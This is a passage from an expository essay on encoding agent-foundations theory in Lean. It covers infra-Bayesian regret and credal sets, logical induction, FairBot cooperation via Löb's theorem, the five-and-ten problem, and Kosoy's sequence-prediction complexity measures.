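The best guarantee is 0.45. The certain payment achieves it, and the bet falls short by 0.05. Under classical regret, the bet's largest regret is 0.05, at *p* = 0.4, where the agent should have taken the payment. The certain payment's largest regret is 0.15, at *p* = 0.6, where the bet would have been better. Lean's kernel would accept either formula as the definition of `regret`.

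The difference is larger when the agent faces the coin repeatedly and *p* can change from round to round. Taking 0.45 every time has no infra-Bayesian regret, so a class containing only this hypothesis is trivially learnable, but it isn't learnable under classical regret. If *p* is 0.6 in a random quarter of the rounds and 0.4 in the others, the coin lands heads 45 per cent of the time, so the agent averages 0.45 whatever it does. Someone who knew *p* in each round would bet only when it was 0.6 and would average 0.4875. The agent can't learn to make up the difference of 0.0375, because past rounds give no information about the next *p*. There must therefore be at least one particular sequence of values on which the agent falls at least that far short.

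If *p* never changes, the classical definition works better. A maximin agent whose only hypothesis is "*p* has some fixed value between 0.4 and 0.6" will take 0.45 forever, since any bet would lower its guarantee. It has no infra-Bayesian regret even if *p* is 0.6 and a few hundred bets would have made that clear. To get an agent that learns, the formalizer has to make each value of *p* a separate hypothesis, though the sentence "*p* is between 0.4 and 0.6" fits both encodings. This matches Kosoy's advice for the traffic lights, which is to treat stable unknowns as the hypothesis and unpredictable ones as choices within the credal set.

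Kosoy calls infra-Bayesian regret the weaker notion and presents this as the drawback of assuming less about the environment. Other papers are less explicit. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces regret as the gap between the reward that "the optimal policy" could expect and the reward the agent gets. It reports that an infra-Bayesian agent had lower worst-case regret than classical agents in one uncertain environment. If "optimal" means optimal for the true environment, that result can't hold in general, because in the coin example the maximin agent has a worst-case regret of 0.15 and the Bayesian agent 0.05. Anyone formalizing the claim would first have to define "optimal".

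### The same confusion among readers

Readers of Gelb's series raised similar questions when its part on credal sets appeared in August 2025. One found the definition oddly complicated because it puts a probability distribution over hypotheses, each hypothesis is a set with no probabilities assigned to its members, and those members are themselves probabilistic. Kosoy replied that averaging regret over hypotheses and taking the regret for the worst hypothesis are both standard in classical theory, and that her own papers use only the worst case. The reader then asked how to assign probabilities to hypotheses when the truth lies outside all of them. Kosoy answered that the hypothesis class probably still contains a coarser description of the truth, which the agent can learn.

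Vinayak Pathak had expected credal sets to enter the definition somewhere else. He started from classical regret in a single environment and proposed a credal set over environments, which is a set of probability distributions over them. The policy's regret would be its largest average regret under any distribution in the set. This equals the worst-case classical regret from the coin example if the set contains every distribution, and the average regret that a Bayesian would use if it contains only one.

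The proposal is elegant because it covers both familiar cases, but the reply was that it does nothing about non-realizability, the problem that no hypothesis is exactly true. In the coin example, a small class of environments may be learnable but will leave out the real one. If the class is wide enough to include every way *p* could change, no policy can make its classical regret vanish. Pathak agreed that he had got sidetracked and forgotten the original goal. A year later he and Kosoy co-wrote the tractability paper, which compares the learner with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis.

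He made this choice even though he is a learning theorist and had read two careful expository posts, so an AI system formalizing "regret" from a short summary could easily do the same.

### Choices the prose leaves open

The following lines encode the lower expectation, along with the structure it needs, for a finite set `X` of complete histories.

```lean
-- Illustrative sketch, not compiled
structure CredalSet (X : Type*) [Fintype X] where
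  dists     : Set (X → ℝ)
  are_probs : dists ⊆ stdSimplex ℝ X
  nonempty  : dists.Nonempty
  closed    : IsClosed dists
  convex    : Convex ℝ dists

noncomputable def lowerExp {X : Type*} [Fintype X]
    (K : CredalSet X) (f : X → ℝ) : ℝ :=
  sInf {v | ∃ P ∈ K.dists, v = ∑ x, P x * f x}
```

The structure stores a set of functions that give each history a number. The line `are_probs` requires the numbers to be probabilities that add up to 1, and the next three lines are the conditions on a credal set. The definition then takes the greatest lower bound, `sInf`, of the expected values of `f` under all members of the set.

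The line `nonempty` is easy to forget. Kosoy and Pathak state it, but Kosoy's earlier thesis defines a credal set only as closed and convex, and the empty set is both. In Mathlib, the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers is 0 by convention. Rewards in the traffic example are all negative because they measure waiting time, so a hypothesis that no environment satisfies would have a guaranteed reward of 0, higher than any hypothesis that some environment satisfies. A lemma that the lower expectation of a constant *c* is *c* can catch this mistake, since it fails for an empty set unless *c* is 0.

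Convexity is more a matter of convenience. Kosoy points out that replacing a set of distributions by its closed convex hull doesn't change any lower expectation, so we can require closed convex sets without losing generality. A formalizer could also allow any nonempty set, but then "*p* is 0.4 or 0.6" and "*p* is between 0.4 and 0.6" would be different objects in Lean even though they always lead to the same decisions, and the library would need a theorem to move between them.

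Whether a set is closed depends on which distributions count as close together. The usual definitions of closeness agree when there are a fixed number of rounds and finitely many actions and observations, but they differ for infinite histories. Suppose a game pays 1/2ᵗ if the first tails comes on toss *t*, and nothing if tails never comes. For each *t*, take the distribution under which the first tails is certain to come on toss *t*, then add all mixtures of these distributions. Every distribution in the resulting set has a positive expected payment, but these payments get arbitrarily close to 0, so there is no minimum. In the weak topology, which Kosoy and Pathak use, the distributions for each *t* approach the history with no tails as *t* grows, so a closed set has to include that history and the minimum is 0. Total variation distance instead measures the largest difference between the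 probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. By that measure the distributions never get closer to the history with no tails, and the set is closed without it.

Gelb's series introduces distances between credal sets through total variation, but its proof that small changes of policy have small effects uses, and needs, the weak topology. Two policies that agree for a thousand rounds and then choose different actions produce complete histories that never coincide, so they are as far apart as possible in total variation. A formalizer who encoded the topology from the explanatory text would find the proposition false.

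A fixed horizon avoids most of this, though it makes the objects depend on *n*. The series instead uses infinite histories and discounts later losses by a factor γ. Learnability then means that regret vanishes as γ approaches 1. The series also uses losses where Kosoy's papers use rewards, so the worst case is the largest expected loss. Anyone building a library would have to pick one convention and prove that the other translates into it.

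Defining policies also requires deciding whether the agent can randomize privately. With credal sets, Kosoy notes, a random decision can have a strictly better guarantee than any deterministic one. In the urn example, betting on either colour guarantees an average of $40, but choosing the colour with a fair coin guarantees an average of $50. That guarantee disappears if the environment can foresee the toss. The series therefore uses deterministic policies and treats a random number generator as part of the environment, which may predict or bias it. In Lean, this choice determines whether a policy returns an action or a probability distribution over actions.

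The type of deterministic policies also needed a correction. The series had described them as a subset of all functions from histories to actions. A reader objected that two functions describe the same policy if they differ only after histories that the policy would never produce. In the reply, the type was corrected to a quotient, in which such functions count as equal. For a trial encoding, it's simpler to keep all functions and accept some duplicates, as long as nobody tries to prove that the best policy is unique.

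Published formulas for regret differ too. Kosoy and Pathak subtract the agent's expected reward against a given adversary from the best guarantee, so regret can be negative. For example, an agent that bets while the adversary keeps *p* at 0.6 earns 0.15 a round more than the best guarantee. The formula here subtracts the agent's worst-case value instead, so regret is never negative. The lemma that regret is at least 0 is therefore provable with this formula and refutable with Kosoy and Pathak's.

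The largest choice is whether to encode credal sets or the general objects of the theory. In Aryal and colleagues' account of the general version for finite problems, each member of the set is a probability distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset *b*, and the value of a quantity *f* under that member is λμ(*f*) + *b*. When the agent makes an observation, the scale shrinks to the probability of that observation, and the offset gains the value of the branches that the observation ruled out.

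A small example shows why the scales and offsets matter. Suppose a light turns green or red, and red ends the game. In the first environment, green has probability 0.8 and red gives no reward. In the second, green has probability 0.2 and red gives a reward of 1. After green, a certain policy has an expected reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. An agent that kept only the updated probabilities would treat the second as the worst case. With scales and offsets, the values are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.82, so the first is the worst case, as it was before the agent saw the light.

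An agent that chooses its whole policy at the start never needs to update, so credal sets are enough for the learnability definition above. A library that also covers updating needs more general objects, because updating a credal set generally produces something that isn't a credal set. It is still unclear how general they need to be. The notation has also changed, and *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the original presentation, now carries a notice that its notation is obsolete.

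An encoding can be tested against existing code, at least for finite problems. Aryal and colleagues published code for a working agent that stores only the corner points of its set of beliefs, which for the coin are *p* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.6. A formalizer could prove in Lean that the corner points determine the lower expectation and then compare small cases with the program's output.

### What one published proof would need

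A good test is a proposition in the third part of Gelb's series: if a countable collection of hypotheses is learnable, and a prior gives each of them a positive probability, then any policies that are optimal on average under the prior will learn the whole collection. An agent designer could then achieve learning by aiming for good average performance.

The published argument has two steps. Learnability means that some family of policies has regret that vanishes on every hypothesis, and the first step shows that this family's average regret under the prior vanishes too. It cuts the infinite sum over hypotheses at a point beyond which the remaining ones have very little total probability. The regrets on the finitely many hypotheses before that point all become small together. The second step supposes that the optimal policies fail to learn some hypothesis. Their average regret then can't vanish,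 which contradicts their optimality.

A formal proof would need at least the following:

- the discounted loss for each γ, with a proof that it lies between 0 and 1;
- a proof that regret also lies between 0 and 1;
- the prior, as a list of positive weights that add up to 1;
- a lemma that policies with the lowest average loss also have the lowest average regret, which holds because the two averages differ by a number that no policy affects;
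- a theorem that allows a limit to pass inside an infinite sum.

The second item requires most of the work if regret is defined relative to the best policy, because that definition requires a proof that a best policy exists. The series proves this using five lemmas and two propositions about compactness and continuity. One of those lemmas refers to policies converging in a metric that is defined for probability distributions, and Lean would reject it until somebody supplied a metric on policies. Defining regret with the greatest lower bound of the losses instead of the smallest loss avoids all of this. Regret still lies between 0 and 1, and the proposition needs no topology.

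Lean would also reject two steps in the main argument. First, the published proof divides by the number at which it cuts off the sum, without ruling out that this number is 0. Choosing a later cutoff fixes this. Second, when the optimal policies fail to learn a hypothesis, the proof assumes that their regret has a limit above zero, and it takes limits inside the infinite sum. But their regret might keep oscillating instead of converging, in which case the limit doesn't exist.

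The proposition survives, with a shorter proof. Let *c* be the prior probability of any one hypothesis. Then for each γ:

*c* × (regret of the optimal policy on that hypothesis) ≤ average regret of the optimal policy ≤ average regret of the learning policy

The left inequality holds because regret is never negative, and the right one holds because the optimal policy has the lowest average regret. The first step of the published proof shows that the right-hand side goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. Since *c* doesn't change, the regret on that hypothesis also goes to 0. Current provers could probably find this repair without help.

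The shorter proof assumes only that regret lies between 0 and 1 and that optimal policies minimize its average. Worst-case classical regret has the first property, and one could define "optimal" so that it has the second. The kernel would then accept the same proof with the wrong definition of regret. A simpler lemma, that every class with exactly one hypothesis is learnable, distinguishes the two definitions. It holds for infra-Bayesian regret because an agent that already knows the hypothesis can follow a maximin policy from the first round. For classical regret, the coin whose *p* keeps changing is a counterexample.

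## A trial encoding of logical induction and decision theory

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a logical inductor as a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits, relative to a deductive process. Most of the terms in this definition are easy to encode, but "efficiently computable" is not, and it appears in nearly every theorem of the theory.

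### The terms of the criterion

A deductive process is a growing stock of proved statements. Formally, it is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, *D*₁ ⊆ *D*₂ ⊆ *D*₃ ⊆ …. In the standard example, *D*ₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the natural numbers) that has a proof of at most *n* characters.

Each day, a market gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1, which serves as the sentence's probability. The prices must be rational numbers that a program can calculate.

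A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day *n* if the labels obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and make everything in *D*ₙ true. A plausible world may still be mathematically impossible. Until the deductive process settles whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the digit is a 7 in some plausible worlds and not in others.

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day *n* lists finitely many sentences and how many shares of each to buy or sell at that day's prices. These numbers may depend on all prices up to that day, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden change in the order. Buying ξ shares of φ at price *p* adds the following to the trader's net worth in a world *W*:

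ξ × (*W*(φ) − *p*), where *W*(φ) is 1 if φ is true in *W* and 0 otherwise

The trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out the strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

The trader exploits the market if the set of its net worths, taken on every day and in every world plausible on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. This means that the trader's possible gains are unlimited even though it risks only a limited loss.

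```lean
-- Illustrative sketch, not compiled
def plausibleWorths (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) (P : ℕ → Sentence → ℚ)
    (T : (n : ℕ) → Strategy n) : Set ℝ :=
  {v | ∃ n, ∃ W : World, Plausible W (D n) ∧
       v = ∑ i ∈ Finset.range (n + 1), worth W P (T i)}

def Exploits (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence) (P : ℕ → Sentence → ℚ)
    (T : (n : ℕ) → Strategy n) : Prop :=
  BddBelow (plausibleWorths D P T) ∧ ¬ BddAbove (plausibleWorths D P T)

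def LogicalInductor (D : ℕ → Finset Sentence)
    (P : ℕ → Sentence → ℚ) : Prop :=
  ∀ T : (n : ℕ) → Strategy n, PolyTime T → ¬ Exploits D P T
```

The type `Strategy n` contains only strategies that use prices up to day *n*. The last definition is the criterion, and `PolyTime` stands for a large body of theory that the sketch omits.

### A trader that waits

Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, …, all of which have proofs in Peano arithmetic, though the proofs may be very long. Suppose also that on each day *n*, the market prices φₙ at 0.9 or less. The market may raise each price to 1 later, when the proof appears, but the price of φₙ on day *n* never reflects the fact that every sentence in the sequence is true.

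A trader can exploit this. On day 1 it buys one share of φ₁. It then buys nothing until the deductive process has produced φ₁, when it buys a share of that day's sentence and waits again. If every price is exactly 0.9, its net worth develops like this:

| Stage | Worst plausible world | Best plausible world |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the first share | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| First share settled | 0.1 | 0.1 |
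| Holding the second share | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 100 shares settled | 10 | 10 |

The trader never risks more than 0.9 and gains at least 0.1 with each settled share. Lower prices would reduce the risk and increase the gain. The trader's net worth therefore has a lower bound but no upper bound, so a logical inductor can't price the sequence this way forever.

The trader has to wait because exploitation depends on possible losses as well as real ones. Suppose it bought a share every day, and the proof of φₖ appeared on day 2*k*. By day *n*, half of its *n* shares would have paid off, for a gain of 0.05*n*. The other half would have cost 0.45*n*, and unless the theorems proved so far rule it out, those shares are all worthless in some plausible world. The trader's net worth in that world is −0.4*n*, which falls without bound as *n* grows, so the trader doesn't exploit the market even though it will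 eventually profit on every share it buys.

The argument uses most of the definition. The deductive process has to reach every sentence eventually, or the trader would wait forever. The plausible worlds provide both bounds, since an unsettled share is worth at least 0 in all of them and a settled share is worth exactly 1. Efficiency constrains two of the trader's tasks, writing down φₙ on day *n* and checking whether its last share has settled. The deductive process may be slow to run, so on day *n* the trader runs it for only *n* steps and keeps waiting if it gets no answer, which delays its purchases but doesn't prevent them. The argument doesn't use continuity, because the trader buys exactly one share whatever the price.

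The example is a useful sanity-check lemma because small changes to the worlds can ruin the definition. If shares were valued only in the world that is actually true, a trader that bought the same true sentence every day would exploit the market unless the price rose to 1. Prices would have to approach 1 on every truth of arithmetic and 0 on every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth, no computable market can do that, so none would satisfy the altered criterion.

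The criterion would be too weak if it ignored plausible worlds and paid out a share only when its sentence was proved. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences that have no proof, although there is a proof that at least one of them is true. A trader who buys ten shares of the first at 20 cents and ten of the second at 30 cents spends $5 on shares that must be worth at least $10 in every plausible world. Because neither sentence will ever be proved, the shares would never pay out, and the market could keep these prices forever and still meet the weaker criterion.

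The definition also needs a consistent deductive process. If the process ever produces a contradiction, no plausible worlds remain and the collection of net worths stops growing. No trader can then exploit any market, so every market is a logical inductor. The lemma about the price of 0.9 is therefore false in Lean unless it assumes consistency. Garrabrant and colleagues state the assumption once, before their list of properties.

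### What the encoding needs

Garrabrant and colleagues use propositional logic and treat a sentence that begins with "for all" or "there exists" as a single unit, so a short inductive type in Lean is enough to represent the sentences in the criterion. Sentences about programs or about the market's own prices need arithmetic, but only some of the later theorems use them.

Trading strategies need more care because they must be continuous functions of the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues build them from prices and rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, maximum and a form of division that can't divide by zero. Suppose the prices in the example dip to 0.9 only now and then. A trader that buys on a few fixed days may miss every dip, so the trader needs to check the price every day. It can't follow the rule "buy if the price is at most 0.9", because the amount it buys would jump at 0.9.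 It can instead buy a full share at 0.9 or less, nothing at 0.95 or more and a proportionate fraction in between, with each purchase scaled so that its unsettled holdings never exceed one share.

Each day's strategy then refers to the strategies of all the earlier days. If the trader writes out these references in full, the expression roughly doubles in length every day, and no efficient program can produce it. A circuit, in which later parts reuse earlier ones, grows only polynomially. Garrabrant and colleagues define strategies as algebraic expressions and compare them to arithmetic circuits in a footnote. A formalizer who read only the definition could store strategies as expression trees and exclude this trader by accident.

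Proving that logical inductors exist requires a fixed-point theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by listing all the efficient traders and combining them, a few more each day, into one large trader. They then look for prices at which this trader cannot profit. The search is circular because the trades and prices depend on each other. They illustrate the problem with a sentence that is true exactly if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that buys one share below that price and sells one share otherwise can profit at any price. A continuous trader might instead buy 10 × (0.5 − *p*) shares at a price of *p* dollars, so it makes no trade at 50 cents.

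The general argument treats the prices of *k* sentences as a point in a *k*-dimensional cube. A map raises each price by the number of shares the trader buys and lowers it by the number it sells, stopping at 0 and 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map leaves some point unchanged. At that point the trader buys only at a price of 1 and sells only at a price of 0, so it can't gain anything. A program can search through rational prices until it finds some that are close enough to that point. *GameTheory (Lean 4)*, the description of a Lean library, lists a proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. Standard proofs of that result use a fixed-point theorem, so this part probably needs little new work.

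Efficient computation is the hardest part to encode. Lean treats two functions as equal if they always give the same output, even if one takes exponentially longer to compute it. Running time therefore isn't a property of a Lean function, so a formalizer has to represent programs as data, choose a machine to run them on and count its steps. That takes only one definition. The larger task is proving that particular traders run in polynomial time, which a paper can claim in a phrase. Garrabrant and colleagues derive twelve groups of properties from the logical induction criterion, largely by describing traders that would exploit any market without those properties, and in Lean each of these traders needs its own proof of running time.

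The undergraduate who wanted a question bank had found that the available libraries lacked computational complexity, but work on it has started. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Lean library that aims to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. *Game Theory in Lean4* describes an optional package with proofs that certain problems about games and fixed points are NP-complete or PPAD-complete, meaning that they are among the hardest problems in the complexity classes NP or PPAD.

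Formalizers can also postpone the problem. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, calls polynomial time "not crucial to the definition". Garrabrant and colleagues chose it because polynomial-time functions are convenient to combine, and they note that a stricter limit would give a faster but less capable inductor. Formalizers could therefore define the criterion in Lean for an arbitrary class of traders, list the properties the class must have, and prove theorems from those properties.

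The class can't include every computable trader. For any computable market, consider the sentence "The market's price for this sentence on day *n* is below 0.5." A trader with enough time can calculate that price in advance, buy one share if it is below 0.5 and sell one otherwise. It gains at least 0.5 each time, and if it waits for each bet to settle before making the next, its losses stay limited. So no computable market would satisfy the criterion. Someone eventually has to prove that polynomial-time traders have the listed properties, because otherwise the library's theorems might be vacuous. That work is long and tedious, but nobody disputes what it means, so it is a good task for an AI prover.

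### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A logical inductor can assign a probability to the sentence "the other program will cooperate", as Levine (2026) suggests in *Math for AI safety*. But it doesn't choose how to respond, which Garrabrant and colleagues list among the limits of their algorithm. One part of decision theory specifies what a program should do in that situation, using proofs instead of probabilities.

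In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. An older solution, CliqueBot, cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots that differ by a single space will defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

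FairBot is a program that cooperates with an opponent *X* if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that *X* cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it as long as the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, because it cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with it. Its behavior against another FairBot is less obvious, since each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's.

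Write □φ for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "φ has a proof in Peano arithmetic", and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is then:

If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ. When φ is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

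Now take two separately written FairBots. Let *A* be the sentence "the first cooperates with the second" and *B* the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA ⊢ □*B* → *A*, because the first FairBot cooperates if there is a proof of *B*.
2. PA ⊢ □*A* → *B*, for the same reason.
3. PA ⊢ (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*), by combining the first two lines.
4. PA ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*), because a proof of both sentences gives a proof of each.
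5. PA ⊢ □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*), from lines 4 and 3.
6. PA ⊢ *A* and *B*, by Löb's theorem.

A proof of *B* therefore exists, so the first FairBot finds it and cooperates. The second does the same with *A*.

The definition has to be exact, because a program with a very similar description behaves quite differently. Exchanging the two actions throughout FairBot's definition gives CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". The same argument therefore shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot.

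PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues prefer to FairBot, is just as sensitive to how it is encoded. FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would score higher. PrudentBot also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It searches for this second proof in Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If a formalizer used Peano arithmetic alone for both searches, the program could no longer cooperate with itself.

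These definitions are ready for a proof assistant. Lines 1 to 6 use only a few rules about □, so a small file could state and prove the result for agents defined by those rules. Proving Löb's theorem takes a little more. It needs a sentence ψ that is provably equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ", along with three facts about provability:

- if PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ;
- PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ);
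- PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

From these, PA ⊢ □ψ → □φ. If also PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ □ψ → φ. This last formula is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ, and hence PA ⊢ □ψ. Therefore PA ⊢ φ.

The laborious part is showing that the actual notion of a proof in Peano arithmetic satisfies the three facts. This requires coding formulas and proofs as numbers, then reasoning about those codes inside arithmetic. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, point out that this can mean working in a formal system inside a formal system inside Lean. They largely avoid this by showing that a sentence holds in every model of the axioms, which implies by the completeness theorem that it has a formal proof. Their library now provides the three facts and the self-referential sentences.

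FairBot as defined above searches through infinitely many proofs, so nobody could run it. A version that can run searches only proofs up to a length *k*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) introduces a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, which implies that two of these programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. The required size is unknown, and Levine lists finding an explicit bound as an open problem.

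*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) encodes the limited version in Lean. The encoding is about 159,000 lines long and took about two months. AI agents wrote most of the code, and the researchers designed the definitions and statements. To trust the results, a reader has to check ten definitions and rely on Saitou and Noguchi's library. Duclaux and colleagues credit an earlier project with the version that has no limit.

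Because of the limit, Duclaux and colleagues had to choose how to write the actions as numbers, which earlier papers had left open. The choice hardly matters when searches are unlimited, but under a limit every extra symbol in a proof counts. They gave the actions two names and added an axiom that one name stands for 0 and the other for 1, without fixing which is which. Exchanging the names therefore turns any proof into another proof of the same length. They used this symmetry to settle an open problem, the game between CupodBot and DupocBot, their name for the length-limited FairBot. If both programs have the same limit, the symmetry implies that they choose opposite actions, and since no opponent can exploit DupocBot, it must be the one that defects. This argument would have failed if they had set "cooperate" to 1 and "defect" to 0. The theorem holds for their proof system, but nobody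 has shown that it holds for every reasonable one.

FairBot's definition seems stable. The forum post *Is there only one FairBot?* compares three formulas written in different contexts and finds them equivalent. AI systems also do well in this area once the definitions exist. An earlier workshop paper by Duclaux's group, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covers all 45 pairings of nine programs, including each program against itself. The group proved all 45 outcomes by hand, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of them again on its own.

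### Choices without an agreed definition

FairBot only has to reason about what its opponent does. Most decision theories also require an agent to consider what would happen if it did something else, which is hard even to state for a program. A deterministic program given a fixed input has only one possible output, so supposing that it had another means supposing something false about arithmetic. A theory of logical counterfactuals would specify what follows from such a supposition, but no definition of logical counterfactuals is generally accepted.

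The obvious encoding uses ordinary implication, and Löb's theorem shows why it fails. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. Let *A* be the amount it takes and *U* the amount it ends up with, so that *U* always equals *A*. The agent searches for a proof of this sentence φ:

(*A* = 5 → *U* = 5) and (*A* = 10 → *U* = 0)

If the agent finds a proof of φ, it takes the $5, because taking the $10 would apparently leave it with nothing. Otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose φ has a proof. Then the agent takes the $5, so the first half of φ is true. The second half is also true, since *A* = 10 is false and an implication with a false premise counts as true. This reasoning can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, so PA ⊢ □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, φ has a proof, so the agent takes the $5.

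Agent foundations researchers call this the five-and-ten problem. Every step is mathematically valid, but the definition mistakenly uses an implication to represent "what I would get if I took the $10".

Updateless choice raises a related difficulty. An updateless agent picks a whole policy in advance and keeps to it whatever it later learns. Suppose Omega, the reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying just costs the agent $100, but an updateless agent still pays.

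With a real coin, this is easy to encode, because the problem specifies the probabilities and what each policy leads to. If Omega uses the parity of a distant digit of π instead, the agent could in principle work out the result before choosing. A logical inductor might assign each parity a probability of about 1/2 on an early day and be certain of the answer much later. An updateless agent has to evaluate its policies using the inductor's beliefs from a particular day, and there is no agreed rule for choosing that day. It also has to work out what would happen if its own program followed a different policy, which again requires logical counterfactuals.

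Formal proposals exist for parts of this. The fifth part of *FUNDAMENTALS OF INFRA-BAYESIANISM* models several such problems, including Omega's coin, as situations that an agent meets repeatedly and learns about. It uses a generalization of credal sets and claims optimal behaviour in cases where the two standard theories, causal and evidential decision theory, fail. Its main theorem requires a condition called pseudocausality, which roughly means that outcomes cannot depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Somebody could encode this proposal in Lean today, but people could still disagree about whether it was the right theory of choice.

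In the paper that introduced FairBot, Barasz and colleagues prove exactly how their agents behave against each other, but they find obstacles to several natural definitions of the "best" agent. A prover can work on how the agents behave without further decisions from theorists. On the question of which agent is best, a formal library can so far hold only the agents, the games and the reasons why particular definitions fail.

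Theorists can at least encode tests for a definition of logical counterfactuals. A Lean file could leave the definition as a placeholder and require any candidate to make the agent take the $10 and pay Omega after tails. A useless definition might also pass, as with the square-root function and its missing inequality, so theorists should use the file to reject definitions, not ask a prover to choose one.

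## Alignment theory that has already been machine-checked

AI agents wrote most of the Lean code for the FairBot results, but people designed the definitions and statements. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (Mayer, 2026) reports that AI systems found the theorem and its proof, then wrote a Lean version of nearly everything in the paper. The theorem addresses an open problem that Vanessa Kosoy published in July 2026, in a series of papers on predicting sequences.

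The series is an attempt to bring her learning-theoretic agenda closer to algorithms that a computer could run. The theorem compares two ways of describing a word (the mathematical term for a string of letters) and is not about agents or goals.

### Predicting sequences cheaply

A predictor guesses each letter of a sequence before seeing it. In *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy (2026) looks for predictors that run fast, have a provable limit on their mistakes, and eventually get almost every letter right on many kinds of patterned sequence. Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that does as well in the long run as any computable predictor, but no computer can run it. Neural networks predict text very well, but mathematicians can prove little about how many mistakes they will make.

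Kosoy measures the complexity of a sequence by the size of its shortest description in some restricted language. She wants a predictor whose number of mistakes is at most that size times some power of the logarithm of the sequence's length *n*. If running time doesn't matter, this is possible whenever there are few enough short descriptions. The predictor can list every description of a given size that fits the letters so far, and guess the next letter that most of them give. Each mistake rules out at least half of the listed descriptions, so the predictor can't be wrong often. But the list is exponentially long, and the problem is to get a similar guarantee from an algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

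One of the languages builds words by interleaving shorter ones. The operation, called zip, takes one letter from each word in turn and stops at the first missing letter. Mayer gives this example:

zip(abc, AB, 1234) = aA1bB2c

Two full rounds produce aA1 and bB2. The third round takes c, finds no third letter in AB, and stops.

A zipline program is a series of zips in which later steps can reuse earlier results. The Thue–Morse sequence, which starts 01101001, has a short one. Begin with *T*₀ = 0 and *U*₀ = 1, then repeat:

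*T*ₖ₊₁ = zip(*T*ₖ, *U*ₖ) and *U*ₖ₊₁ = zip(*U*ₖ, *T*ₖ)

This gives *T*₁ = 01, *T*₂ = 0110 and *T*₃ = 01101001. The length doubles each time, so *T*₁₀ has 1,024 letters. Its program needs 19 zips of two words each, which makes 38 references to words or letters. The zipline complexity of a word *x*, written ZLC(*x*), is the smallest number of references in any program whose output begins with *x*.

Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction II*, also introduces a language based on copying. Each line of a description either gives one letter or states that the letters at some evenly spaced positions repeat those at other evenly spaced positions. Every letter must be given directly or copied from an earlier position. The smallest possible number of lines is the arithmetic repetition complexity, ARC(*x*). Counting positions from 0, five lines describe the Thue–Morse sequence to any length:

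- *x*[0] = 0
- *x*[1] = 1
- *x*[2*t*] = *x*[*t*] for *t* ≥ 1
- *x*[4*t* + 1] = *x*[2*t* + 1] for *t* ≥ 1
- *x*[4*t* + 3] = *x*[*t*] for *t* ≥ 0

Kosoy has a polynomial-time predictor for the copying language. Its mistakes grow at most in proportion to ARC(*x*) × log *n*. Nobody knows a comparable predictor for the interleaving language. If every word with a short zipline program also had a short description by copying, one predictor would serve for both. She proved that

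ARC(*x*) ≤ 2(∛(2*n*) + 1) × ZLC(*x*)

and asked whether the cube root was really necessary. Replacing it with a power of log *n* would have solved the prediction problem for interleaving.

Mayer's answer is that the cube root can come down to a fourth root but no further:

ARC(*x*) ≤ 2*n*^(1/4) × ZLC(*x*)

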